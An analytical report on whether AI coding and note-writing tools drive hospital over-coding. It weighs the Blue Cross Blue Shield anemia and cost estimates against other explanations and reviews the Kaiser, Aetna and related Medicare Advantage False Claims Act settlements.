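Wennberg and colleagues used commercial claims for hospital stays between April 1, 2022 and March 31, 2025. They first looked at all types of stays, counting a stay as complex if its DRG required a CC or MCC. The share of complex stays rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the 10% of hospitals where it grew most, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the other 90%.

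Among the complex cases, maternity stays with D62 stood out. Doctors often treat this anemia with a blood transfusion, which hospitals report under specific procedure and revenue codes, so the researchers could count both the diagnosis and the treatment. The share of all maternity stays with a D62 code rose from 6.8% to 9.3%, while the share with a transfusion rose from 1.0% to 1.1%.

The researchers then split the hospitals with more than 250 maternity stays into two groups. High-growth hospitals were those where the D62 rate grew by about 30% or more in relative terms, for example from 4% to 5.2%.

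| Hospitals | D62, spring 2022 | D62, early 2025 | Transfusions, spring 2022 | Transfusions, early 2025 | Transfusions per 100 D62 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-growth | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 20, then 10 |
| Others | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 14, then 13 |

(The last column divides the transfusion rate by the D62 rate.)

At the high-growth hospitals, D62 coding rose by 8.3 percentage points and the transfusion rate by 0.4. Wennberg and colleagues call the transfusion rate relatively flat, although it rose by half from a very low base. Each 100 additional D62 codes came with only about 5 additional transfusions, compared with 20 per 100 codes at the start. On average, the women who received the extra codes therefore needed much less treatment than the women who had the code in 2022.

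Both over-coding and correcting earlier under-coding would produce this pattern. Coders are much more likely to miss anemia in a woman whose blood count was somewhat low than in one who received two units of blood, so if a hospital starts finding the cases it used to miss, most of them will be mild. Claims can show that a hospital changed how it records anemia, but someone has to read the charts to check whether the new codes are correct.

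### The audit of one hospital system

One Blue Cross and Blue Shield plan reviewed charts from a hospital system that was among the largest national outliers in complex coding growth. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of the system's maternity stays with D62 rose from 2.9% to 23.5%. Across all admissions, its D62 rate rose from 5.8% to 10.9%, while the rate at other hospitals in the same market rose from 4.5% to 5.1%. The plan reviewed maternity cases with its own board-certified obstetrician and found that fewer than 20% met established clinical criteria for the anemia.

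This is the strongest evidence in the brief. If the audited cases were typical, fewer than 4.7% of the system's maternity stays in 2024 (a fifth of 23.5%) had a valid D62 code. Even if none of the 2022 codes were valid, finding genuine missed cases could explain at most 4.7 points of the 21-point rise, so most of the increase at this system would be over-coding.

However, the brief doesn't report how many charts the obstetrician reviewed, which criteria the obstetrician applied or how the plan selected the charts. The obstetrician worked with the insurer that was paying the bills. The plan also reports no audit of an ordinary hospital, so it is unclear how many D62 codes elsewhere would pass the same test. Because the plan picked an extreme case, the 20% figure can't be applied to the rest of the high-growth group.

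In the audit, the obstetrician judged whether the patient had the condition, while a coder mainly checks whether the provider documented it and whether it affected care. If a clinician added anemia to the record by clicking yes to a software prompt, the diagnosis could pass the coder's check even if the patient did not meet the clinical criteria. A hospital that checks only whether its codes match its documentation could miss this problem.

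### From extra codes to dollars

Wennberg and colleagues estimated the cost by comparing actual spending in 2024–2025 with what the insurers would have spent if the mix of complex and simple stays had not changed since 2022–2023.

In this invented example, an insurer pays for 1,000 stays a year, at $15,000 for a complex stay and $10,000 for a simple one. 500 of the stays were complex in the earlier period and 560 in the later one.

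- Actual spending: 560 × $15,000 + 440 × $10,000 = $12.8 million
- Spending at the earlier mix: 500 × $15,000 + 500 × $10,000 = $12.5 million
- Estimated cost of the change: $300,000

The same prices appear in both calculations, which keeps price increases out of the result. In general, the estimate is

***N* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀) × (*P*c − *P*s)**

where *N* is the number of stays, *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the earlier and later complex shares, and *P*c and *P*s are the prices of a complex and a simple stay. In the example, this is 1,000 × 0.06 × $5,000.

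The formula counts every additional complex stay, whatever the reason. Suppose 20 of the 60 extra complex stays involved sicker patients and another 25 had a valid diagnosis that coders would previously have missed. Only the remaining 15 are over-coded, so the overpayment is $75,000, a quarter of the estimate. The formula also assumes that the mix of stays would otherwise have stayed the same, but the share of high-severity stays in Medicare was already rising before 2020. An estimate that continued that trend would be lower.

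With this method, Wennberg and colleagues attribute about 20% of the growth in inpatient costs per member to coding intensity. Those costs rose about 9% from 2023 to 2024 in plans with roughly 62 million members, so coding would account for about 1.8 percentage points of that rise.

One study put the added cost of D62 in maternity stays at $22 million over the study period. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, a web page about the same research, gives that figure for one year. The association's press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing...*, suggests that more aggressive coding with AI may account for about $663 million of inpatient spending and $1.67 billion or more of outpatient spending. HFMA (2026) reported the total less cautiously, as $2.3 billion in spending that AI-enabled coding "drove".

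The transfusion comparison and the audit both concern D62 in maternity stays, which accounts for only about 3% of the $663 million. For the rest of the inpatient figure, the brief shows that complex coding increased but doesn't check the diagnoses against treatment. It covers only inpatient claims, so it offers no method for checking the outpatient figure, which makes up most of the total.

### The $942 million estimate

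The association published a second estimate on September 24, 2026, comparing inpatient billing in 2024 and 2025 with 2023 (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, Reuters). More intense coding added an estimated $942 million to the insurers' costs over the two years, and $653 million of that (69%) came from secondary diagnoses. The association's insurers cover more than 100 million people, so if the estimate applies to all of them, the added cost is less than $5 per person per year.

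This time the association looked at patients who had major bowel surgery. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, coding of partial intestinal blockage rose 55% and coding of excess acid in the body rose 33%. Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, told Reuters that treatment had not increased to match. For example, more patients had a diagnosis of anemia, but transfusions did not increase.

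The percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 55% increase could be a rise from 2% of patients to 3.1%, or from 20% to 31%, and the effect on spending would be ten times as large in the second case. The bowel surgery results make it less likely that the anemia finding was limited to maternity wards, although the same organization produced both findings.

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, said that a sharp increase in documented complex conditions "appears to have added" $942 million. The figure therefore measures growth in complex coding, and the link to AI is a separate inference, though headlines attributed the whole amount to AI. In Muoio (2026), *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, Hashmi says that there "may be an element of correct coding" but that technology-enabled upcoding is more likely. The American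 Hospital Association replied that the analysis "lacks the context needed" to assess how the tools affect quality, access or spending.

### Other explanations for the rise

Neither estimate separates hospitals that used AI from hospitals that did not. Wennberg and colleagues rely on timing and list press releases in which vendors and hospitals announced new tools, but they don't report D62 rates for those hospitals. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association says it also reviewed hospitals with publicly disclosed AI use and often saw sharp increases in complex coding. It gives figures for one facility, where a complexity rating rose 6.7% after it announced its switch to AI, compared with 0.9% at others in the state. One selected facility can't show what usually happens after adoption.

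The timing is also less clear than the insurers suggest. Wennberg and colleagues treat 2022 and 2023 as a baseline before significant AI adoption, but more than half of the 13-point increase at the fastest-growing tenth of hospitals came during that period. The complex share there had risen from 46.8% to 54.2% by the last quarter of 2023. The association itself cites a 2023 survey in which 46% of hospitals and health systems used AI in billing, coding and claims. If that survey is roughly right, many hospitals were already using AI during the baseline period, and many of them must have been among the 90% with slower growth.

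The researchers put hospitals in the high-growth group because their D62 rates had grown, so the group was bound to show growth. This problem is worse at small hospitals, where rates vary more by chance. A hospital with 250 maternity stays over three years has about 21 per quarter. If its true D62 rate is a steady 8%, it will average 1.7 cases per quarter, but it could easily report one case in the first quarter and three in the last, which would triple its measured rate with no change in coding.

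Chance probably doesn't explain most of the rise. Judging by the overall D62 rates, high-growth hospitals handled a little over a quarter of all maternity stays, and an 8-point increase is large for a group of that size. Still, the gap between the two groups is probably exaggerated. Grouping the hospitals by when they adopted a tool would avoid this exaggeration.

Part of the rise in D62 coding at the high-growth hospitals could be catching up. They started at 4.0%, while the other hospitals started at 7.9% and ended at 8.2%. Reaching 8.2% would have required a rise of 4.2 points, about half of the actual increase. The other half took them above their peers. This split depends on how the researchers define the groups. A chart on the association's web page shows high-growth hospitals going from 3% to 15% and the rest from 5% to 7%, so catching up would explain only a third of the rise. The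 other hospitals' rate isn't necessarily correct, since they may also under-code or over-code.

Even without AI, a hospital that assigned a documentation specialist to its maternity ward could see its D62 rate jump within months. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* notes that not all documentation departments review obstetric cases. Those that do often record this anemia, especially after cesarean sections. According to LaPointe, vendors similarly say their software corrects years of under-documentation. A provider-side expert gave HFMA the same explanation for the March findings. That explanation could well be true of many hospitals, but it doesn't fit the audited system, where more than four-fifths of the reviewed cases failed the clinical criteria.

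The American Hospital Association's explanation, that patients are older and sicker and simpler cases have moved out of hospitals, does little to account for the maternity results. Women giving birth are not part of the aging population it describes, and hospitals haven't moved many easier deliveries to outpatient clinics. A general increase in bleeding would also have raised the use of D62 at the other hospitals, where it barely changed.

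The hospitals' argument is stronger against the dollar estimates, which include every kind of stay that has more than one severity level. If a hospital moves its simplest operations to outpatient care, its remaining inpatients will be sicker on average, and the share of complex stays will rise even if coding doesn't change. The American Hospital Association also cites new coding guidelines, but the evaluation and management changes it names apply to visits, so they can't explain the increase in anemia diagnoses after childbirth.

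A transfusion is only one treatment for anemia. Doctors may give iron for milder cases, or repeat the blood count and wait. Under the coding rules, monitoring alone can make a documented diagnosis reportable. Even the hospitals without rapid growth had only about 14 transfusions for every 100 D62 codes in 2022, so at least 86% of the women with the code received no blood. The absence of a transfusion is therefore weak evidence that any single claim was over-coded. A sudden change in the ratio of transfusions to codes is stronger evidence, and it would be stronger still if iron treatment and repeat blood counts had also failed to rise.

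Length of stay is another possible check. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee's *Why AI in medical billing matters for health care costs* reports that more patients nationally have a sepsis code, although many of them didn't receive matching treatment and often had shorter stays. Shorter stays are surprising for a life-threatening reaction to infection, but earlier detection and better care could also explain them, so this check needs chart review as well. The insurer's own costs for an unnamed blood problem in new mothers rose by more than $2.6 million between 2021 and 2024, while treatment stayed fairly flat.

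Blue Cross and Blue Shield companies would pay less if regulators or hospitals accepted their conclusions. They haven't named the high-growth hospitals, so outsiders would find it difficult to check the findings. The American Hospital Association adds that some insurers describe their members as sicker when their own payments depend on it, then dispute how sick the same kinds of patients are when hospitals bill for them. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't show that the D62 codes are right.

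### Comparing adopters with non-adopters

Insurers and hospitals disagree more about why coding intensity has risen than about whether it has. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, convened a working group with both. Axios reports that plans and providers in the group agreed that intensity had increased, particularly in 2025 as note-writing tools spread. According to Advisory Board (2026), the institute's director, Caroline Pearson, says that investors, insurers and providers all privately attribute some of the increase to these tools.

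Vendors' advertising also suggests that these tools raise coded severity. Among the announcements that Wennberg and colleagues collected, Ambience reports a 4% increase in coding complexity at John Muir Health, which it credits to more precise documentation. Arintra reports 5.1% more revenue at Mercyhealth. SmarterDx says its software found $11.3 million a year in new revenue at McLaren Health Care and $5.3 million at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences. Vendors choose their best results to announce, so these figures probably overstate the typical effect. But the industry can't easily advertise higher coded severity to hospitals and also deny that its tools raise it. *Policy brief*, a 2025 article in *npj Digital Medicine*, describes a shift in the marketing of note-writing tools, from saving doctors time to capturing revenue through more intensive coding.

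Hospitals have other reasons to buy the software. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* cites one developer's report that a five-hospital system cut its emergency departments' annual coding costs by more than $1 million.

The best independent comparison comes from outpatient care. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,565 physicians at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF) from January 2023 to April 2025. Of these, 698 adopted one of two AI note-writing tools and 867 did not. The study used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in billing after physicians adopted a tool and subtracts the change among physicians without one. This removes trends that affect both groups, such as a new billing rule.

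The study measured billing in relative value units, the points that Medicare uses to price physicians' services. Adopters billed 0.04 more units per visit (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.07), saw 0.80 more patients per week and billed 1.81 more units per week. At Medicare's 2025 rates, the increase per visit is worth about $1.29, and the weekly increase is worth $3,044 per physician per year. By comparison, Ambience advertises an extra $13,000 per clinician per year.

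Some of the gain came from seeing more patients, not from coding. UCSF describes 0.80 more visits per week as a 2.8% increase, which implies about 29 visits per week. At that volume, 0.04 more units per visit would add roughly 1.1 units per week, or about 60% of the total gain. Given the wide confidence interval, the true share could be anywhere from a third to all of the gain.

Billing in the two groups followed parallel trends before adoption, which makes the comparison more credible. But physicians chose whether to use the tool, and those who did may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The share of claims that insurers denied did not change. UCSF takes this as a sign that the AI-written notes met insurers' standards, but it is weak evidence that the billing was accurate, because insurers can pay a claim without reading the note. Holmgren and colleagues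 call for further research into whether the increase reflects more services, more accurate coding or upcoding.

Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* summarizes a larger study at several institutions. The study examined clinicians' time and visit numbers, which can't show a change in codes.

The analytics company Trilliant Health found much larger changes in *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, but it had no comparison group. It examined six health systems that had announced they were using note-writing tools. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new patients.

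Much of that rise probably had other causes. The systems adopted the tools late in the period, and new rules in 2021 changed how doctors choose the level of a visit. Nationally, the share of physician office visits billed under 99214, a high-level code for established patients, rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. That 6.5-point increase, which includes practices with and without AI, is close to the low end of the range at the six systems.

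Trilliant Health considers fraud unlikely because it would require a conspiracy among vendors or unrelated physicians. That may be right, but over-coding can happen without one. If several health systems buy products that favor higher codes, their billing can rise together even though everyone involved believes the codes are correct. Trilliant also suggests comparing the recorded visit with the billed code, which would be a much better test than another study of claims.

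*Clinical evaluation of MiADE* shows how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. MiADE is a tool that suggests diagnoses for clinicians to record during a visit. Across 12,309 outpatient consultations, the average number of problems or diagnoses recorded per consultation rose 36% after the tool went live, from 0.665 to 0.904. But only 14 of the 40 clinicians with consultations in the study received any suggestions. Suggestions can't directly explain any increase among the other 26. Training, reminders or the attention that comes with a new project may have led clinicians to record more.

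None of these studies compares secondary diagnoses at hospitals with and without inpatient coding software, the subject of the dispute over the $942 million. The results at UCSF make a small effect on outpatient billing plausible, but they don't measure how often coding software adds an unsupported diagnosis to a hospital claim. Insurers could test this more directly with data they already have. They could find out when each hospital in the press releases started using its tool, then compare its D62 rates before and after that date with those of similar hospitals that started later.

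### Running the check inside a hospital

A hospital can do this better than an insurer, because it has the laboratory results, the drug orders and the date when each department started using the software. A reasonable procedure is:

1. List the secondary diagnoses that have grown most since the software went live, and use the grouper to find which ones raise payment.
2. For each diagnosis, write down what care should accompany it before looking at the data. For D62, this might be a repeat blood count, iron or a transfusion. For hyponatremia, it might be a repeat sodium test or an order to restrict fluids.
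3. Plot the monthly rates of the diagnosis and the care, starting at least a year before the software arrived. If some departments don't use it yet, plot theirs as well.
4. Draw a random sample of charts with the code from before and after the change. Remove the dates and any sign of whether software suggested the code, and have reviewers judge both whether the patient had the condition and whether the coding rules allow it.
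5. Review some charts without the code too, to see how many valid cases the hospital still misses.

The hospital needs the sample from before the change to separate new errors from old ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that D62 rises from 4% to 12% of maternity stays, and reviewers find that 80% of the earlier codes and 60% of the later ones are valid. Valid codes have then risen from 3.2% to 7.2% of stays, and invalid codes from 0.8% to 4.8%, so half of the 8-point increase is corrected under-coding and half is new over-coding. A hospital that reviewed only the later charts would know that 40% of its D62 codes were wrong, but not that the software had also found many real cases. It might switch the tool off when it would do better to keep the suggestions and reject more of the wrong ones.

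## Approving diagnoses found by searching old records

Medicare Advantage insurers were searching medical records for unreported diagnoses long before generative AI. In risk adjustment, a diagnosis counts for only one year, so a clinician has to record it again every year. The searches produce long lists of possible diagnoses, and the insurer needs a clinician or coder to approve them.

The most detailed court filings on this process concern Kaiser Permanente, a California-based group of insurance plans and medical practices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* reports that five Kaiser organizations agreed in January 2026 to pay $556 million to settle claims that they had reported invalid diagnoses. The settlement did not determine liability, so the accounts below are allegations. They are still useful because the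 government and a former Kaiser physician described internal emails, audits and approval rates that companies rarely publish.

### From an old record to a new diagnosis

Medicare groups the diagnoses that raise risk-adjustment payments into categories and pays once per category, however many diagnoses a member has in it. A search therefore looks for categories in which the insurer has reported nothing for the member that year. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States’ Amended Complaint-in-Intervention* (2022), the government describes three kinds of search at Kaiser:

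- "Refresh" listed diagnoses that clinicians had recorded in earlier years, typically the past three, but not yet in the current one.
- "Data mining" used algorithms to look for conditions that nobody had ever diagnosed, based on keywords, test results and medications. One version used natural language processing, which is software that analyzes ordinary written text. Kaiser's Southern California region developed it, and Kaiser later extended it to every region.
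- "Chart review" was a Colorado program that paid physicians to read members' records and look for new diagnoses from a list of more than 50 that raised payment.

A diagnosis found by searching old records justifies a payment only if it comes from a face-to-face visit. If that was an outpatient visit, the diagnosis must also have required or affected the patient's care at the visit. A clinician who sees the search result before an appointment can ask about the condition and treat it. After the visit, the insurer can only ask the clinician for an addendum, a dated addition to that visit's note.

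Addenda have legitimate uses. A physician who adjusted a patient's insulin but forgot to record the diabetes can add it afterward, because the diabetes did affect the visit. In the government's first example, by contrast, a patient saw a Northern California physician about rib pain in March 2012. The X-ray report mentioned hardening of the aorta as an incidental finding, but the physician told the patient that the X-ray looked normal. Almost three months later, a Kaiser employee sent the physician a query suggesting a diagnosis of aortic atherosclerosis. The physician added it to the March note, and Kaiser received $2,780.16 for it.

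The patient may well have had a hardened aorta, but the government alleges that the condition had nothing to do with the visit. The addendum put the diagnosis in the record under the physician's name, so a reviewer has to compare the addendum with the original note to find the problem.

### Why adding without removing inflates the total

Suppose a group of patients has 1,000 valid diagnoses. Clinicians have reported 900 of them, along with 100 diagnoses that the records don't support. The total of 1,000 happens to be right because the two errors cancel out.

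The insurer now searches for missing diagnoses. Its reviewers find all 100 and approve no incorrect ones. The insurer then reports 1,100 diagnoses, which is 10% too many, even though every addition was correct. The reviewers could not have prevented this, because nobody asked them to check the 100 unsupported diagnoses the insurer had already reported.

In general, let *U* be the number of unsupported diagnoses already reported and *M* the number of valid ones missing. The total is too high by *U* − *M*. If a one-way search finds a share *r* of the missing diagnoses, the total is too high by

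***U* − (1 − *r*)*M***

As the search improves, *r* approaches 1 and the excess approaches *U*. Once the diagnoses still missing no longer outnumber the unsupported ones, better software makes the total less accurate. A two-way review also removes a share *q* of the unsupported diagnoses, so the excess becomes (1 − *q*)*U* − (1 − *r*)*M*.

James Taylor, a physician who directed coding at Kaiser's Colorado medical group, gives figures from a two-way audit in his whistleblower complaint. Kaiser's lawyers attached the complaint to Kaiser Permanente's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss Relator Taylor’s Third Amended Complaint* (2023). In 2010, Kaiser's Northern California region checked 4,566 diagnoses from the previous year. It found no supporting documentation for 1,781 of them (39%), which it blocked, and found 475 valid diagnoses that were missing. The table shows what each approach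 would have reported.

| Approach | Unsupported diagnoses kept | Missing diagnoses added | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1,781 | 0 | 4,566 |
| One-way search | 1,781 | 475 | 5,041 |
| Two-way review | 0 | 475 | 3,260 |

The one-way total is 55% higher than the two-way total. Auditors often choose diagnoses they already suspect, so the 39% may not be typical. Taylor calls this audit a "short-lived anomaly" and alleges that Kaiser's other reviews usually looked only for codes to add. In one review of records from outside hospitals in Colorado, Kaiser allegedly added codes the hospitals had missed and ignored evidence against the codes they had reported.

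### What the government alleged about Kaiser

In its *Intervenor United States Notice of Partial Intervention* (2021), the U.S. Department of Justice joined Taylor and other whistleblowers in their claims about diagnoses "improperly added via addenda" and declined all their other claims. The government alleged that Kaiser added nearly 500,000 diagnoses this way in California and Colorado between 2009 and 2018 and received about $1 billion for them, or roughly $2,000 each.

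According to the government, the searches often ignored evidence against a diagnosis. Kaiser might run an algorithm at the start of the year, flag a patient as obese, and query the physician months later without mentioning that the patient had since lost the weight. In Colorado, Kaiser queried physicians whose patients used oxygen and suggested a breathing disorder that occurs only in obese people. One physician added this diagnosis for a patient who was 5'9" and weighed 108 pounds. In another case, a physician assistant who had examined an obese patient's knee added malnutrition to the note. Kaiser had also queried the patient's primary care physician, who documented that the patient was not malnourished, but Kaiser didn't tell the assistant.

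The government also alleged that Kaiser searched only when a diagnosis would increase its payments. It did not run the algorithms on patients in traditional Medicare, for whom it received no risk-adjustment payments. When two auditors discussed searching for a condition linked to a deadly cancer, a manager replied that the strategy was to look only for conditions in the payment models. This selectivity makes it harder to defend the program as a way of finding untreated illness.

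Kaiser's queries to physicians allegedly broke professional standards that it had adopted for its own staff. In its guidance at the time, AHIMA told organizations not to steer a clinician toward a particular diagnosis, mention payment, or introduce information from outside the record of the visit. In a 2012 query, a physician was told that an X-ray showed aortic atherosclerosis and was asked to add it in an addendum. Another physician had diagnosed "failure to thrive" and didn't answer a query about cachexia, a severe wasting syndrome. A senior colleague then wrote to her that Kaiser received "significant additional resources" for coding cachexia, and she added the diagnosis two days later.

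The U.S. Department of Justice defines a query as any communication to a physician after a visit about adding, changing or deleting a diagnosis. A software-generated prompt displayed after a visit would fit that definition just as an email does.

**Accepting a suggestion was much easier for physicians than rejecting it.** To accept, they could type a short command that inserted a ready-made statement into the record, such as "I recall this encounter". In Northern California, physicians who rejected a suggestion had to justify the decision in writing, and staff who had never seen the patient reviewed it. Physicians who accepted a suggestion generally faced no review. One manager wanted to keep reviewing rejections because physicians might otherwise be less likely to add diagnoses. Some facilities also tied bonuses to the share of suggestions that physicians addressed.

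At Kaiser in Colorado, the coding director told supervisors that physicians should spend no more than a minute on a query and that she could do "two a minute". In 2014, the chart-review program there sent 10,900 queries, which led to 9,432 addenda (87%) and $17.4 million in revenue. A high acceptance rate can result from good suggestions or from leading queries. Kaiser's compliance staff raised concerns about leading queries, and Kaiser later deleted more than 10,000 of the program's diagnoses. It deleted them as a group, so the deletions don't show how many patients lacked the condition.

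Physicians added more than 150,000 of the diagnoses, over 30%, to the record more than 90 days after the visit, including over 6,000 added more than a year after it. The share of addenda written more than 90 days after the visit rose from 13% in January to over 50% in December, when Kaiser was trying to meet annual targets. Part of that rise is expected, because more of the year's visits are over 90 days old by December. Still, few physicians could reliably remember after several months whether they had considered a condition they hadn't written down.

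According to the government, Kaiser audited more than 27,000 Northern California records with added diagnoses in 2015 and found errors in about 75%. A second audit in 2016 found errors in about 60%. The errors included late and badly documented addenda as well as conditions the patient didn't have. These rates can't be applied to all of Kaiser's diagnoses, because the auditors targeted addenda after an earlier review had found problems with them.

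The allegations about cachexia come closest to a controlled comparison. Physicians in Northern California, which had a search program for cachexia, added the diagnosis by addendum more than 120 times as often as physicians in Southern California and Colorado, which had no such program. Kaiser audited the cachexia diagnoses that physicians had added after a query and found that the documentation was missing or contradicted the definition more than 90% of the time. Kaiser allegedly left the algorithm unchanged for several years.

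None of this is good evidence of automation bias. Some physicians objected strongly, and one coder reported that over half the physicians she dealt with felt "forced" to add diagnoses. A physician who agrees because refusing takes longer, or because a bonus depends on it, may not trust the software. According to an internal Kaiser document, some clinicians approved diagnoses without properly reviewing the record, but the incentives could explain that too.

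### What Taylor alleged about language-processing software

The government chose not to pursue Taylor's separate claims about software. He alleged that from about 2009 Kaiser ran visit notes through a language-processing program to find new diagnoses. Two coders then checked the results, and Kaiser labeled a diagnosis a "True Positive" if both confirmed it. This is close to the computer-assisted coding hospitals use now, except that two people approved each diagnosis instead of one.

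According to Taylor, many of the confirmed codes were still wrong. Kaiser's Hawaii region audited its confirmed codes before submitting them and found that 29% were errors. A manager there told Taylor in October 2014 that the rate was still 20%. Taylor reviewed more than 100 confirmed codes from Colorado and found 10% were wrong. If his sample was random, the true rate in Colorado was probably between 5% and 18%. He doesn't say how many codes the Hawaii figures are based on, and the regions may have counted errors differently.

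Taylor's explanation is that the software picked up conditions from the problem list, a running list of a patient's diagnoses, and the coders approved these conditions without evidence that anyone had considered or treated them at the visit. If that is right, the second coder added little protection, because both coders applied the same wrong rule. A second reviewer helps most when they are likely to make different mistakes from the first.

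Each region decided what to do with the confirmed codes. Hawaii had a coder and a physician audit all of them. Colorado submitted them without further review, and the Northwest region did the same except for cachexia. Taylor also alleged that Kaiser built the program without a way to check codes already submitted, although it used commercial products elsewhere and several on the market could do this.

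In Colorado, Kaiser used a filter from about 2010 to early 2012 that held back certain high-risk diagnoses until a coder had reviewed them. According to Taylor's figures from July 2011, coders rejected 2,435 of 13,272 diagnoses (18%), including 47% of those for strokes and 15% of those for abnormal heart rhythms. Taylor alleges that Kaiser ended the filter because it was costing too much revenue.

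### Kaiser's answer and the settlement

Kaiser denied wrongdoing throughout. In a public statement, Kaiser Permanente (2022) called its practices "well-reasoned and good-faith interpretations" of the program's requirements. After settling, it described the case as a dispute about documentation and said it wanted to avoid the delay, uncertainty and cost of a long lawsuit, according to Becker's *Kaiser Permanente agrees to pay $556M to resolve Medicare Advantage whistleblower allegations*.

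Many of the aortic atherosclerosis addenda could reflect a documentation dispute, in which the patient had the condition and the disagreement was over whether it mattered at the visit. Such a dispute doesn't explain a diagnosis of malnutrition in an obese patient. The government alleged both kinds of error but didn't say how many of the 500,000 diagnoses involved each.

Kaiser Permanente argued that Taylor had to show why Medicare would have refused to pay for each type of coding error. A false statement violates the False Claims Act, the main federal law against overbilling the government, only if it is "material", meaning that it could influence the decision to pay. In 2016 the Supreme Court gave an example: if a health contract required American-made staplers, using foreign ones would not automatically make the bills fraudulent. As for the software, Kaiser argued that Taylor had identified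 about ten wrong codes in Colorado, couldn't name a specific diagnosis, and hadn't shown that the codes broke any binding rule.

The judge had accepted part of this argument in November 2022. He dismissed Taylor's claims about broken coding rules for lack of detail but allowed him to try again, and he left in place the claims against Kaiser's Colorado organizations about conditions that patients did not have. He observed that "[l]ooking for ways to increase revenue is not in and of itself illegal". The ruling suggests that a diagnosis the patient never had is easier to challenge in court than a real one that wasn't reportable. But the judge contrasted Taylor's complaint with the government's, which had tied the errors to specific coding guidance, so real diagnoses that weren't reportable can be challenged too.

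The settlement covered the government's addenda claims and certain claims by Taylor and by Ronda Osinek, the former Kaiser coder who filed the first lawsuit in 2013. The two whistleblowers will share $95 million. The government's announcement mentions mining patients' histories but not language-processing software, and it doesn't divide the money between claims, so nobody can tell from the $556 million how strong Taylor's case about the software was. On March 16, both sides asked the court to end the government's case by filing the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal of the United States’ Amended Complaint-in-Intervention* (2026).

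### Aetna, DxID and the August 2026 settlements

Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million in a settlement that the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory compares with Kaiser's in *DOJ Turns Up the Heat on Medicare Advantage Plans*. The government alleged that Aetna ran a one-way chart review in 2015, adding new codes without making the same effort to delete unsupported ones. It also alleged that between 2018 and 2023 Aetna reported diagnoses, such as morbid obesity, that the records didn't justify, and that it didn't adequately repay the money when internal reviews found problems. The law firm describes no code-suggestion software in its account of these allegations, and the one-way review was enough for the government to bring a claim.

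Independent Health, an insurer, allegedly set up its own contractor, DxID, to search charts and ask clinicians to add missed diagnoses retroactively. DxID charged no upfront fee and kept 20% of the money it recovered, so it earned more from each successful addition and nothing from a deletion. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Focus on Medicare Advantage Yields $100 Million FCA Settlement* (2025) reports that the two companies and DxID's chief executive settled for up to $100 million in December 2024, and doesn't mention code-suggesting software in this case either. Independent Health also had to accept five years of outside audits of its patient records. The government had not publicly announced such an agreement for Kaiser when the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims wrote *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Settle Medicare Risk Adjustment Fraud Case for $556 Million*.

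Three more settlements followed in August 2026, with medical groups that receive a share of the insurers' payments. The Villages Health System in Florida agreed to pay the most, $541.5 million. The government alleged that some of its codes came from amendments to records that the treating clinicians had neither initiated nor approved. Complete Health paid $14.2 million over allegations that included giving coders and physicians incorrect guidance, and Monogram Health agreed to pay $2.4 million over four groups of diagnoses. WilmerHale's *Recent DOJ Settlements Highlight False Claims Act Scrutiny of Medicare Advantage Providers* does not describe any of the three settlements as involving AI.

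Of these cases, only Kaiser's involved allegations about software that proposed diagnoses, and only Taylor focused on codes that coders had confirmed from the software's output. But the government's theory doesn't depend on the technology, so it would apply equally to a language model that searched records only for codes to add.

### What counts as "knowing"

The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. It covers bills to Medicare and other federal programs, but not a hospital's bills to a commercial insurer for privately insured patients.

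The government has to show that the defendant acted "knowingly", which the Act defines in three ways:

- The defendant actually knew that the information was false.
- The defendant deliberately avoided learning whether it was true.
- The defendant acted in reckless disregard of whether it was true.

The government doesn't have to prove a specific intent to defraud, but it must show more than an honest mistake or ordinary carelessness. Medicare has acknowledged that an insurer's certification of its data is not "an absolute guarantee of accuracy".

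Suppose a hospital's coders approve 98% of the software's suggestions, usually within a few seconds. That alone wouldn't prove recklessness, because the suggestions might be correct. The case would be stronger if coders had complained that the software kept suggesting hyponatremia from a single sodium result and managers had told them to work faster. If an audit then found that 30% of those codes were unsupported and the hospital kept billing as before, the government could argue that the managers actually knew the hospital was billing unsupported codes.

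The hospital couldn't rely on a person having approved every code, especially if it had made it hard for reviewers to refuse. Physicians wrote the addenda in the government's case against Kaiser, and two coders confirmed each code in Taylor's case. The government and Taylor focused instead on how Kaiser had organized those approvals and what its managers had learned from audits and complaints.

### Ignored audits and the duty to repay

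An organization that submits an incorrect claim by honest mistake can still become liable later, because the False Claims Act also applies to anyone who knowingly conceals or improperly avoids an obligation to repay the government. Federal law generally gives an organization 60 days after identifying a Medicare overpayment to report and return it. The rules that the U.S. Department of Justice cites also require Medicare Advantage insurers to conduct a timely inquiry when there is evidence of payment-related misconduct, and then to take corrective action such as repayment.

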